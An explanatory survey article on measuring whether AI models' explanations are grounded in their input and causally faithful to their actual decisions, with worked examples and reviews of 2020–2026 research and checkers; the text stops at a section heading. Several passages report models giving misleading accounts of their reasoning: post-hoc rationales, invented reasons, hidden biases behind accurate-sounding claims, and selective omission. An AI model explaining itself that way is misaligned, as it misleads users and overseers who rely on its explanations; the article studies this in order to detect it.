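# Groundedness and Faithfulness of Explanations Written by AI Models

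## What it means for an explanation to be grounded or faithful

An AI model that judges a contract, an X-ray or a video clip can also write an explanation of its judgment, which many papers call a "rationale". This explanation is often the only account of the process that a user gets to read. Groundedness is how well the explanation matches the input, meaning whether the contract, X-ray or clip contains what the explanation mentions. Causal faithfulness is how well the explanation matches the model's actual process, meaning whether the stated reasons produced the answer. An explanation can do well on one and badly on the other, and smooth, confident writing is not evidence of either.

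### A worked example

Suppose that a model receives this note from a food inspector and has to decide whether the kitchen passes:

> Visited the Harbour Street kitchen on 3 March. Refrigerator at 9 °C. Floors clean. Date labels on all stored food.

The model answers "fail" and explains:

> The refrigerator was at 9 °C, the stored food had no date labels, and the kitchen had already failed an inspection last year.

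A claim is a single statement that someone could check on its own, and this explanation contains three. The note supports the claim about the temperature. The claim about labels is contradicted, because the note shows it to be false. The claim about the failed inspection is unsupported, because it is neither in the note nor implied by it. Groundedness is the degree to which the input supports an explanation's claims, so this explanation scores one out of three if all claims count equally.

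Suppose the city's records show that the kitchen did fail last year. The claim about last year is then true but still unsupported, because the model never had the records. Factuality means truth about the world, and judging it can require evidence from outside the input. A claim can also be grounded but false, as "9 °C" would be if the inspector's thermometer gave a wrong reading. If the model had attributed its guess to the inspector ("the note records a failed visit in October"), that would be fabricated content, meaning specific details that a model presents as coming from the input although they are not in it.

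Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to a reader, whether or not it is true. Missing labels and past failures are common reasons for a kitchen to fail an inspection, so a reader without the note will find all three claims about equally convincing.

Causal faithfulness is the degree to which the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Testing it requires experimenting on the model, not just rereading the note. One experiment is to change the temperature in the note from 9 °C to 3 °C and see whether the verdict changes. Another is to restore the 9 °C and change the address. If the model fails every kitchen on Harbour Street at any temperature, the temperature was not the reason, even if the explanation quotes it accurately.

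*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a detail inserted into the input if and only if that detail changed the model's answer. The score can then be the correlation, over a whole dataset, between *I*, which is 1 if the answer changes and 0 if it does not, and *M*, which is 1 if the new explanation mentions the detail and 0 if it does not. Without the "only if", an explanation could do well by listing everything in the input. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) instead starts from the principle that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs, and finds that models' explanations of their own answers do help.

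Neither rule observes the model's reasoning directly. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, treats all such tests as proxies that rest on different assumptions, and regards their validity as an open problem. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that removing a comma can change a model's output. A verdict that changes after an edit therefore does not prove that the edited detail was one of the model's reasons.

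### The four combinations

Groundedness and causal faithfulness vary independently, and the kitchen can illustrate every combination:

| | The stated reason produced the verdict | Something else produced the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **The note supports the reason** | "The refrigerator was at 9 °C." With 3 °C in the note, the model answers "pass". | "The refrigerator was at 9 °C." The model fails every kitchen on Harbour Street. |
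| **The note does not support the reason** | "The food had no labels." The model misread the note, and the misreading tipped the verdict. | "The food had no labels." The model fails every kitchen on Harbour Street, and the labels are an invention. |

An explanation that cites the accurate temperature but hides a bias about the address is hard to catch, because a checker who compares it with the note will find nothing wrong. *Mitigating Misleadingness in LLM-Generated Natural Language Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Maes, Michiels and Smets, 2025) constructs a similar example from film recommendations. A service recommends *The Bourne Identity* "because it is an action movie with a spy protagonist", like others the user enjoyed. This description of the film is true, but the service picked it because people with similar tastes liked it, and the spy protagonist played no part in the choice.

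Groundedness and causal faithfulness have also diverged in measurements. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four small vision-language models (which take images and text and answer in text) judge whether a picture was persuasive for a given message and explain why. They used a stronger model to score groundedness. To test causal influence, they used an image editor to weaken the evidence cited in the explanation, then checked whether the model's confidence in its original answer fell. Training on explanations by larger models raised average groundedness from 61.5% to 79.3%, but sensitivity to the cited evidence fell below its level in the untrained models, most clearly in one of the four. Lee and colleagues suspect that the models learned from the training texts to mention many real details, including ones with little bearing on the decision.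 The editing test is rough, since an edit can also alter other parts of the picture, but these results make it hard to treat groundedness as a stand-in for causal faithfulness.

The clearest evidence of explanations that are neither grounded nor faithful comes from experiments in which researchers chose the model's answer. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) asked models whether sentences about sport were plausible, and pushed them toward the wrong answer by adding a fixed vector to their activations, the lists of numbers that represent a model's internal state. In one case, the model had stated a true premise and answered correctly. After the push, it gave the wrong answer and supported it with the premise that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the models kept their premises true but drew a conclusion that did not follow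 from them.

A reason that a model invents can still be the one its answer depends on. In a task about spotting anachronisms, Cox and colleagues replaced each model's written reasoning with a version containing a planted mistake. Every model changed its answer more than half the time, so those answers depended on false statements in the text.

An explanation can be grounded or faithful and still support a wrong answer. Patil (2025), in *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, compared the explanations of one model, DeepSeek-R1, with the words that simple linear classifiers relied on for the same texts. Explanations of wrong answers cited more misleading cues than explanations of correct answers did, but those cues were in the text.

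### Where the distinctions come from

The word "hallucination" entered the field through machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the sentence being translated. Research on summarisation divided it into finer categories. For *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Maynez, Narayan and colleagues had three annotators read one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles and mark every passage that the article did not support. One article concerned Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London. One system's summary mentioned "former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which Maynez and colleagues called an intrinsic hallucination because it combines words from the article into a claim the article does not support. Another system's "Nigel Goldsmith" was an extrinsic hallucination because the name Nigel does not appear in the article. A third summary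 dated the election to 2016, which was a factual hallucination because the date is correct but the article does not give it.

Between 73% and 79% of each system's summaries contained something that all three annotators marked, as did 76.9% of the summaries written by BBC journalists, who had added background they knew. The systems' additions were rarely as accurate, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were wrong. The systems and these percentages are long out of date, but researchers still use the categories.

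Definitions of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" vary between papers. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), later surveys use "intrinsic" for statements that contradict the source and "extrinsic" for statements that the source cannot verify. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses "extrinsic" for statements that contradict the training data or external reality. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) uses "intrinsic" for anything that the supplied context does not support. The correct but unsupported "2016" is therefore extrinsic for Maynez and colleagues, intrinsic for Agnimo and colleagues, and not a hallucination for Kalai and colleagues, who use the word only for falsehoods. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid this confusion.

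*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) replaced the catalogue of errors with a single test. A statement *s* is attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The statement must first make sense by itself. "He was 25 years old" does not, so the annotator uses the conversation to expand it into "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album *Wonderwall Music* was released". A paragraph with Harrison's birth date and the album's release date supports the expanded statement, because his age can be calculated from the two dates. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left out factuality, treating whether the source should be believed as a separate question with its own tests.

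The idea of causal faithfulness comes instead from research on making models interpretable. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) objected that researchers often confused it with plausibility. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model made the prediction. This may be worse than giving the judge no explanation. They also argued that people cannot assess causal faithfulness by reading, because "if they understood the model, interpretation would be unnecessary". Measuring whether users make better decisions does not help either. If a system highlighted random meaningful words when its answer was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would soon learn which answers to trust, but the highlights would not show how the model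 reached them. Because every explanation simplifies and a counterexample can always be found, Jacovi and Goldberg argued for grading faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no.

The two lines of work both use the word "faithfulness", but in different senses. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) gives both within a few lines. In October 2025, *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* used the word for reasoning that is causally relevant to the answer. Two months later, *Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) used it for reasoning steps that match the image. According to arc42, a software-architecture project that collects definitions of quality, what Microsoft and Google measure as "groundedness" is nearly the same as what Amazon measures as "faithfulness". From here on, "groundedness" means that the input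 supports the explanation, and "causal faithfulness" means that the stated reasons produced the answer. Results that researchers report as "faithfulness" appear under whichever of the two they measured.

### Why a model writes reasons that its input does not contain

A language model learns to produce text that is likely given what came before. Maynez and colleagues observed that this objective scores a summary word by word against a human example and does not necessarily reward support from the document. When the human examples add outside facts, as the BBC's did, a model that imitates them learns to add claims too, but without the journalist's knowledge of which additions are true. In the kitchen case, "the food had no date labels" is likely to follow "the kitchen fails because", whatever the note contains.

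Clean training data would not remove the problem. Kalai and colleagues proved that a model that fits the distribution of its training text well will still produce errors, at a rate at least roughly twice that at which the same model, used as a classifier, would confuse valid and invalid statements. The effect is strongest for arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as whether a particular kitchen failed last year. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong before any further training. Further training often rewards guessing, because most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for "I don't know". The theorem applies only partly to unsupported claims, because it concerns false statements and an unsupported claim may be true.

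A model may also settle on its answer before it writes its reasoning. Cox and colleagues trained a simple classifier on activations from just before the written reasoning began, and on most tasks it predicted the final answer well, scoring above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On logic puzzles, where the models benefited most from working in writing, it scored only 0.69 to 0.88. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found the same for a model's decision to call an outside tool. When they altered that decision, the reasoning text often rationalised the new one. If the answer comes first, the model is likely to write reasoning that fits it, even if nothing in the input does.

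### Four choices behind every test

Any test of groundedness requires decisions about what counts as a claim, what counts as evidence, how the evidence must relate to the claim to support it, and who or what does the checking. Each decision can change the score, but papers do not always report them.

Whether an explanation counts as grounded depends first on how much of it is judged at once. Lee and colleagues gave each explanation a single mark, grounded or not, and by that standard the kitchen explanation would score zero rather than one in three. Other tests split the text into small claims and check each one, though some leave out part of the text. *RankJudge* (2026), a method for building tests of AI judges, skips claims of absence such as "X doesn't mention Z" unless the context directly contradicts them. Uppaal and colleagues check only the steps in which a model describes the image,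 not the logical steps. Liu and colleagues also warn against treating a hedged claim such as "X is likely true" as though it were "X is true".

Liu and colleagues give a model a passage in which Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and ask where he lives. The answer "Sherlock Holmes is a fictional character and has no real address" is true but contradicts the passage. Whether it counts as an error depends on whether the test gives priority to the passage or to facts about the world, and someone has to decide that before scoring starts.

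The standard for support can be strict or lenient. *RankJudge* accepts paraphrases and reasonable inferences across several statements. *A Hybrid Retrieval and Reranking Framework for Evidence-Grounded Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) accepts a claim only if the evidence directly justifies its full meaning, and treats indirect or incomplete evidence as no support. "The refrigerator was too warm" could well pass the lenient standard and fail the strict one, because the inspector's note gives no temperature limit. Exact quotation is an even weaker relation. *Evaluating Aviation Safety Knowledge Extraction with SmolLM2* (2026) measures it on accident narratives but cautions that it shows only where the words came from. For example, a model could quote "Floors clean" word for word as its reason for failing the kitchen.

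Tests also differ in how they treat claims that the evidence neither supports nor refutes. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) keeps them as a separate outcome. Liu and colleagues mark them "unknown" and do not count them as hallucinations, so their test would not flag the claim that the kitchen failed last year. The human annotators whose labels Agnimo and colleagues used would flag it.

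The checker may be a person, a program or another language model, known as an LLM judge. Agreement among three people who marked explanations for Lee and colleagues was 0.68, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. GPT-5 with a plain prompt scored only 0.145 against their majority verdict on a similar scale. Better guidelines, worked examples and a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, raised that to 0.418. Lee and colleagues made those changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. *MISHAP-Bench* (2026), a test for models that answer questions about sound, added improvements to its judge one at a time. The largest gain in agreement with people came from a rubric that defined what counted as supported for each question. Letting the judge search the web made little difference.

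## Explanations of documents: splitting text into claims and checking each one

Documents are the easiest input to check an explanation against, because the evidence and the explanation are both text. A document such as a contract supports a sentence if it entails the sentence, meaning that if the document is true, the sentence must be true too. Researchers were training models to recognise entailment between short texts years before language models could write long explanations. But an explanation usually makes many statements, and a single verdict on the whole can hide an error in one of them. Researchers therefore usually split the explanation into claims and check each one. They have since applied this method to images and activations, where the evidence is not text.

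### The standard procedure

The current procedure goes back to FActScore (Min et al., 2023), which breaks a biography written by a language model into "atomic facts", has another language model check each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and reports the share that the source supports. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026) point out in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* that this measures factuality. The same steps measure groundedness if the source is the document that the model received.

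Suppose that an insurer's model reads this report by a plumber:

> Called to 14 Mill Lane on 2 June. Water under kitchen sink, cabinet floor swollen. Cold-water hose split near the tap. Hose dated 2019. Replaced hose. No mould.

The model recommends that the insurer refuse to pay for the damage, and explains:

> The plumber visited 14 Mill Lane on 2 June and found water under the kitchen sink. The cabinet floor had swollen. The cold-water hose, which dated from 2019, had split near the tap. The plumber replaced it and found no mould. The owner had known about the leak for months.

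A checker would then go through five steps:

1. Extract the claims. A language model usually does this. The first sentence alone contains three claims: the plumber visited 14 Mill Lane, the visit was on 2 June, and there was water under the kitchen sink. The whole explanation contains ten.
2. Make each claim understandable alone. "The plumber replaced it" becomes "The plumber replaced the cold-water hose".
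3. Find the relevant passage. The plumber's report is short enough to use whole, but in a long document the sentence that matters may be one among hundreds.
4. Test entailment. The passage may support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
5. Combine the verdicts into a result for the explanation.

There are two basic ways to do the last step. Let *s* be 1 for a claim that the document supports and 0 for any other claim. The share supported is the average of *s* over all *n* claims:

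share supported = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₙ) / *n*

The any-failure flag instead marks the explanation as ungrounded if even one *s* is 0. The plumber's report supports nine of the ten claims in the insurer's explanation, so its share is 0.9, but the flag still marks it as ungrounded. The failed claim, about how long the owner had known, is the only one that gives a reason to refuse payment, yet it counts equally in the share with the claim about the date of the visit. The model could raise the share to 0.95 by adding ten accurate details from the report, but the flag would not change.

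The flag has the opposite weakness. It gives the same result whether a long explanation contains one small error or is entirely invented, and longer explanations have more chances to fail. It suits an auditor deciding which explanations a person should reread. The share is more useful for comparing models, as long as the explanations are similar in length and nobody reads 0.9 as "nearly right".

### Two designs from 2026

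HallDetect, the system that Oukelmoun and colleagues describe, runs on a single consumer graphics card and uses a language model only for the splitting. The prompt tells the model to copy each claim exactly as it stands, even if it looks wrong. A splitter that rephrases might otherwise correct the very mistake that the checker is supposed to find. HallDetect then cuts the document into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which gives up to 31 overlapping passages, from the whole text down to a sentence or a few. A small entailment model compares a claim *c* with each passage *k* and outputs probabilities for entailment (*E*), contradiction (*C*) and neither. The score of the claim is

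score(*c*) = max over *k* of *P*(*E* | *k*, *c*) − max over *k* of *P*(*C* | *k*, *c*)

and the two maxima may come from different passages. Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with a news story in which a mayor says that a new rail line will shorten commutes and a councillor votes against it. The claim "Mayor Ortiz opposed the expansion" gets at most 0.18 for entailment and 0.86 for contradiction, so it scores −0.68. The claim that the new stations will have underground parking gets 0.06 and 0.21, or −0.15, because no sentence says much about it either way. (The probabilities are illustrative and do not come from a logged run.)

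HallDetect subtracts the geometric mean of the claim scores from 1 and flags the answer if the result is at least 0.5. It also flags any answer in which a claim scores zero or less. This is close to flagging every answer that contains a failed claim, but an answer can still pass if a claim scores just above zero. For example, an answer with nine claims at 0.95 and one at −0.02 is flagged, but if the last score is +0.02, the formula gives about 0.35 and the answer passes. Claims that the document does not mention tend to score near zero, so a very small difference in their scores can decide whether the answer is flagged.

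HallDetect caught 96% to 100% of the bad summaries of news articles, depending on which language model did the splitting, but only 58% to 64% of the summaries it flagged were bad. The same entailment model, applied once to the whole article and the whole summary, caught 52% of the bad summaries, and 83% of the summaries it flagged were bad. This comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting the summary, because HallDetect also splits the article, and Oukelmoun and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. Every method they tried did much worse on summaries of dialogue, where at most 22% of HallDetect's flags were correct.

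The second design comes from software testing. In retromorphic testing, one program turns an input into an output, and a second program works backwards from the output to see whether it leads to the original input. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the model that answers a question as the first program and builds a checker to act as the second. A language model splits the answer into claims without seeing the document, so the document cannot influence how it words them. A judge model then compares each claim with overlapping chunks of the document, each 25 sentences long by default. If any chunk contradicts the claim, the judge's first verdict is that the claim is contradicted. Otherwise, one supporting chunk is enough to count it as supported. In a second pass, the judge checks each claim against the whole document, using the first verdict only as a hint about where to look.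 RT4CHART flags the answer if any claim is contradicted or unsupported after this second pass.

The second pass matters when the evidence is scattered. In an example by Yu and colleagues, several sentences of a policy together limit a promotional extension to the free-trial plan and to new users who have verified their identity, and set its length at seven days. One claim in an answer is that new users with a verified identity can extend the free trial once, by seven days. No chunk contains all the sentences needed to support this claim, so only the second pass finds support for it. Another claim, that the trial includes priority email support, fails both passes because the policy never mentions it.

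On a set of 408 answers and summaries, RT4CHART caught 72% of those with errors, and 85% of its flags were correct. Its F1 score (a combination of the two rates, with 1 as the maximum) was 0.776, against 0.424 for the best competing detector. Splitting explains only a small part of this lead, because the same judge model, GPT-4o mini, scored 0.727 when Yu and colleagues gave it the whole document and answer in a single prompt. Splitting made a large difference in finding the faulty words, with an F1 of 0.404 against 0.081. The second pass raised the share of bad answers caught from 66% to 72% on this set, but left the overall score unchanged on a larger one. RT4CHART was also much better at detecting errors than at classifying them. On the larger set, it correctly labelled only 41% of the contradictions between document and answer.

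### What goes wrong in splitting

Every step after splitting the text depends on the list of claims. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) sets out five requirements for that list. Each claim should follow from the original sentence, be possible to confirm or refute with evidence, make sense on its own, and be a size the checker can handle. Together, the claims should cover everything checkable in the sentence.

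Splitting can easily drop small words that change a claim's meaning, and the result can then be wrong even if the entailment test works perfectly. If "found no mould" becomes "found mould", the checker will report a contradiction that the explanation does not contain. A lost word can also hide an unsupported claim. "The hose had split only near the tap" goes further than the plumber's report, but without "only" it passes. Yu and colleagues tell their splitter to keep negations, quantities, time expressions and words such as "may".

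Pronouns also cause trouble, and Oukelmoun and colleagues call them the main bottleneck in HallDetect. If a claim doesn't include the name its pronoun refers to, the entailment model may report a contradiction where there is none. The prompt asks for claims that are both exact copies and standalone sentences, but "She voted against it" cannot be both. Rewriting such claims makes them readable but can silently correct the model's errors, so a designer has to risk either false contradictions or hidden errors.

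Splitting text into more claims does not always make checking more accurate. Magomere and colleagues had one small model split the same sentences with two different prompts, and passed the claims to the same checker. On sentences from biographies by ChatGPT, the FActScore prompt produced about 11 claims per sentence and an F1 score of 73.7 out of 100. A prompt from a later method, VeriScore, which looks only for verifiable claims, produced about 3 claims per sentence and an F1 score of 82.8. Part of the reason may be that a sentence counted as supported only if all its claims did, so each extra claim gave the checker another chance to reject a supported sentence by mistake. If a checker wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, independently of each other, a supported sentence passes 91% of the time when split into 3 claims and 72% of the time when split into 11. Fragments that have lost their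 context probably lower the score further.

Magomere and colleagues trained a splitter with rewards for well-formed claims and for correct verdicts by the checker. It averaged 71.75 over six test settings, compared with 65.5 for the FActScore prompt, and produced about a third as many claims. The reward came from one checker, so a different claim size could well be best for another checker.

Splitting can hide errors even if every resulting claim is accurate, because some errors lie in the connection between claims. Suppose the insurer's model had written, "The hose dated from 2019, so it was overdue for replacement when it split." A poor splitter would produce only "The hose dated from 2019" and "The hose split". The report supports both, but the unsupported claim that the hose's age made it overdue for replacement is missing. Magomere and colleagues therefore have their splitter identify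 causal, temporal and other relations before it writes the claims.

Selective omission is harder to deal with. For the Harbour Street kitchen, a model could explain a "pass" by writing that the floors were clean and all the stored food had date labels. The inspector's note supports both claims, so the share supported is 1 and the flag stays off. The explanation is still misleading, because it leaves out the refrigerator at 9 °C. Splitting the explanation more carefully wouldn't reveal this, since the method only checks whether the source contains what the explanation mentions. Finding the omission requires a second check of whether the explanation includes the important facts in the source.

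### How reliable the human labels are

Researchers judge automatic checkers by how well they agree with people, so errors in the human labels distort these evaluations. Most benchmarks have one label per summary, and by the usual definition a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, asked whether annotators apply that rule or accept a summary when most of it is right.

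The study had no human labels for single sentences, so it used five open-weight language models to judge every sentence in four benchmarks. It then combined each model's verdicts by taking either the minimum or the mean. The minimum matches the strict rule, since it is 1 only if all sentences pass. The mean gives partial credit, so a three-sentence summary with one error gets 0.67. If people followed the strict rule, their labels should correlate more strongly with the minimum. On two benchmarks, the labels correlated more strongly with the mean for all five judges, and on the other two they did so for three of the five. On HaluEval, the largest benchmark with 20,000 summaries, the correlations for the best judge were 0.47 with the mean and 0.39 with the minimum. Neither correlation is high, so both rules leave much of the annotators' labeling unexplained.

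A noisy judge could make the minimum look worse even if people followed the strict rule, because one false alarm changes the minimum from 1 to 0 but moves the mean only a little. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how many errors a judge could make before noise alone would explain the result. An annotator then labelled 492 sentences from 100 summaries by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts. The best judge, Qwen3-32B, disagreed with the annotator on 10% to 14% of the sentences, depending on the benchmark. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, disagreed on 29% for one benchmark. All five judges stayed below the calculated limits.

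Those error rates are low enough for the statistical argument, but they would be a problem for anyone using the same judges with an any-failure flag. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of supported sentences, each independently, a summary of eight supported sentences has a 57% chance of at least one false alarm.

Zhang and colleagues also looked for individual mistakes by picking out summaries that people had passed but all five judges had rejected. In one benchmark, the judges all rejected 40% of the summaries that people had passed, and in another only 2%. An annotator then reviewed a sample of these summaries by hand. Of the 78 sentences that all the judges had rejected, 61 were unfaithful to the source. Some of the errors were invented details or wrong names, and others were scraps of website text that had ended up in the summary.

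This affects how researchers should read rankings of automatic checkers. If human annotators accept a text in which one sentence in ten is unsupported, a checker that also accepts such texts will agree with them more often than a strict one.

Yu and colleagues found a related problem in RAGTruth, a popular benchmark for answers based on retrieved documents. When other researchers relabelled 408 of its examples, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then relabelled the whole test set of 2,675 and found 1.68 times as many faulty answers as the original labels showed. They used a language model to find the 1,546 cases where it disagreed with the old label, and two of the researchers reviewed each one. Where the model agreed with the old label, the label mostly stayed the same. A spot check of 70 of these cases found over 98% correct, but the data could still contain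 errors that both people and the model tend to miss.

### How reliable the automatic checkers are

When most items are good, a judge can agree with people at a high rate and still miss most of the bad ones. An appendix to *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. People and AI judges decided whether short descriptions, which the researchers had drawn from a model's activations, matched the code that the model went on to write. People marked 122 of 130 descriptions as matching and 8 as failures. GPT-5 agreed with them on 93.8% of the items but caught only 1 of the 8 failures. A judge that always answered "yes" would also have scored 93.8%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 agreed on 96.2% and caught 6 of the 8. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, shows the difference more clearly, at 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.69 for Claude. Eight failures are too few for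 a precise estimate, and comparing a description with code is not the same as comparing a claim with a document. But the same problem can arise with any judge when failures are rare, which is a good reason to ask what share of the failures it caught.

Balanced accuracy avoids this problem by averaging the success rates on supported and unsupported claims, so a judge that always answers "yes" gets 50%. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) lists results on LLM-AggreFact, a collection of 11 human-labelled datasets. The best general model listed, Qwen3-32B, reached 77.6%, and MiniCheck, a specialised checker less than a quarter of its size, reached 77.4%. On one of the datasets, made up of answers to experts' questions, no listed model scored above 61%.

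Later models do better. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested checkers on the same 11 datasets and one more. GPT-4o averaged 76.1 out of 100, GPT-4.1 averaged 83.0, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning averaged 84.4. The paper's own checker, also called FaithLens, has only 8 billion parameters but did better than GPT-5.2. It is unclear how close these scores are to the best possible, because the human labels also contain mistakes, and a checker would lose points for finding an error that the annotators had missed.

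FaithLens and HalluGuard also explain their verdicts, which helps a user find the faulty passage, but someone may have to check the explanation too. Si and colleagues reward an explanation during training if it leads a weaker model to the correct verdict. This encourages clear explanations, which will probably cite real evidence in most cases. But an explanation with an invented detail would earn the same reward if that detail led the weaker model to the correct verdict.

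Marinov (2025), in *Evaluating Faithfulness of LLM Generated Explanations for Claims*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested checkers in a more direct way, by adding material that did not belong. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, judged claims that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had covered and wrote a justification based on the evidence. Marinov scored the justifications with four metrics:

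- G-Eval asks a language model for a grade.
- FactCC is a classifier that learned from artificially corrupted sentences.
- QAGS turns the explanation into questions and looks for the answers in the evidence.
- UniEval puts a yes-or-no question about consistency to a trained model.

Marinov then added one, two or three sentences to each justification and scored it again. Adding three sentences about something unrelated lowered FactCC's average score from 0.92 to 0.70 and UniEval's from 0.75 to 0.44. Adding sentences that were on topic but not supported by the evidence had little effect. After three such additions, three of the four metrics' averages were slightly higher, and the fourth had fallen only from 0.95 to 0.87. The four metrics also ranked the original justifications very differently, with no rank correlation above 0.09.

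One limit of the experiment is that Marinov ran G-Eval with a small model instead of GPT-4, the model it was designed for. Another is that a language model wrote the unsupported sentences, and Marinov confirmed that they were not in the evidence with a similarity measure, which is a weaker check than reading them. The pattern is still worrying, because models are likely to invent on-topic additions. A model explaining a verdict on unemployment figures, for example, is more likely to invent a plausible unemployment figure than to bring up an unrelated subject.

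### Checking an explanation without a source

Sometimes there is no document to check against, such as when a user asks an open question and the model answers from what it learned in training. In *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Kohli, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead check whether earlier statements in the explanation support each new one.

The method first splits the explanation into segments. A language model then judges whether small sets of earlier segments entail a later one, make it plausible, contradict it or have no bearing on it. An ordinary program then searches backwards from each segment for at least one set of earlier segments that supports it. Every member of that set must also be supported, all the way back to the question or case description. A segment with no incoming support is called an "orphan", and one that has some support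 but whose chain breaks further back is called "unsupported".

Kohli and colleagues tested this on 40 real cases from children's urology. A model had recommended a next step for each patient and explained why, and two physicians had labelled the 305 segments of these explanations. When four open-weight language models judged the segments directly, they accepted 95% to 99% of the sound ones but rejected only 4% to 23% of the flawed ones. Stronger commercial models rejected more of the flawed segments, though GPT-5.4-mini still rejected only 43% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 41%.

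With the search method, the four open-weight models rejected 51% to 64% of the flawed segments, but they also accepted far fewer of the sound ones (52% to 59%). Kohli and colleagues combine the two rates in a balanced score that is 0 for a judge that accepts everything. The four models' scores rose from 0.08–0.37 to 0.55–0.58. This is a large gain, but tossing a coin for each segment would give 0.50, and GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.57 as a direct judge. One reason for the modest result may be that the physicians judged whether a statement was clinically right, while the method measures whether the rest of the text supports it, so a correct statement without a stated reason counts as an orphan.

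The types of failure may be more informative than the scores. In the medical explanations, 38% to 46% of the segments were orphans and only 6% to 10% had broken chains. In solutions to mathematical olympiad problems, the two were about equally common. The medical explanations often included plausible remarks that weren't connected to the case, whereas the mathematical solutions more often included derivations that failed at some step.

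The method cannot detect a false starting point, as Kohli and colleagues acknowledge. The search stops at the question or case description, and the method does not test whether that is true. Suppose a user asks, "Why did the Harbour Street kitchen fail, given that it had rats?" The model answers that rats contaminate food, that contaminated food is dangerous and that the inspector therefore had to fail the kitchen. Each step follows from the one before, and the first follows from the question. If there were no rats, the explanation has no basis, yet every segment passes. The same can happen if the language model mistakenly accepts a false statement early in the explanation as plausible, because later statements that depend on it are then approved too. Rechecking the links between the statements would not help, because the links are sound. Only evidence from outside the text could show that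 the first statement is wrong.

### How well current models stay within a document

Two public leaderboards measure how well models stick to a document, but the available figures predate the strongest models of late 2026. FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, gives a model a document and a request, and language models judge the response. In the original version (Google DeepMind, 2024), they decide separately whether the response properly addresses the request and whether the document supports it. A response has to pass both checks, so a model cannot do well by writing one safe sentence. The score is the average over three judge models and 1,719 examples.

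Google DeepMind (2025) released an updated version in December 2025 as part of a larger set of tests. The accompanying paper, *The FACTS Leaderboard*, reports grounding scores of 74.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude 4.5 Opus. Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall result across the four tests but scored lower on grounding than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. General progress does not seem to improve grounding automatically.

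Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, ranks models by how often they add unsupported material when they summarise a document, and now uses a newer set of test documents. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces May 2026 rates of 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. Here, too, the largest Claude model had a higher rate than the smallest.

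These rates come from Vectara's own automatic detector and may be too low. When Yu and colleagues ran Vectara's detector on their two relabelled datasets, 89% to 100% of the answers it flagged were faulty, but it found only 27% of the faulty answers in one set and 61% in the other. Vectara's researchers say they built a newer judge because of the limitations of existing detectors. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes this judge as a language model that is given examples of errors marked by people before it assesses an answer.

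## Explanations of images: safety verdicts on memes

An explanation of an image can be split into claims much as an explanation of a document can. But a checker can't search an image for a supporting sentence as it could search a contract, except in any words printed on the image. A person or model has to look at the image to check each claim, so the result depends on how well they can see what it shows.

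Multimodal safety guards are models that judge whether a combination of image and text is harmful. Many now explain their verdicts, which could help a human moderator spot a mistake. Memes are hard for them to judge because the harm often depends on the picture and caption together. An explanation can mention things that aren't in the picture, or describe the picture correctly and still be wrong about the harm. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of error in *When Safety Rationales Hallucinate*.

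### One meme, two scores

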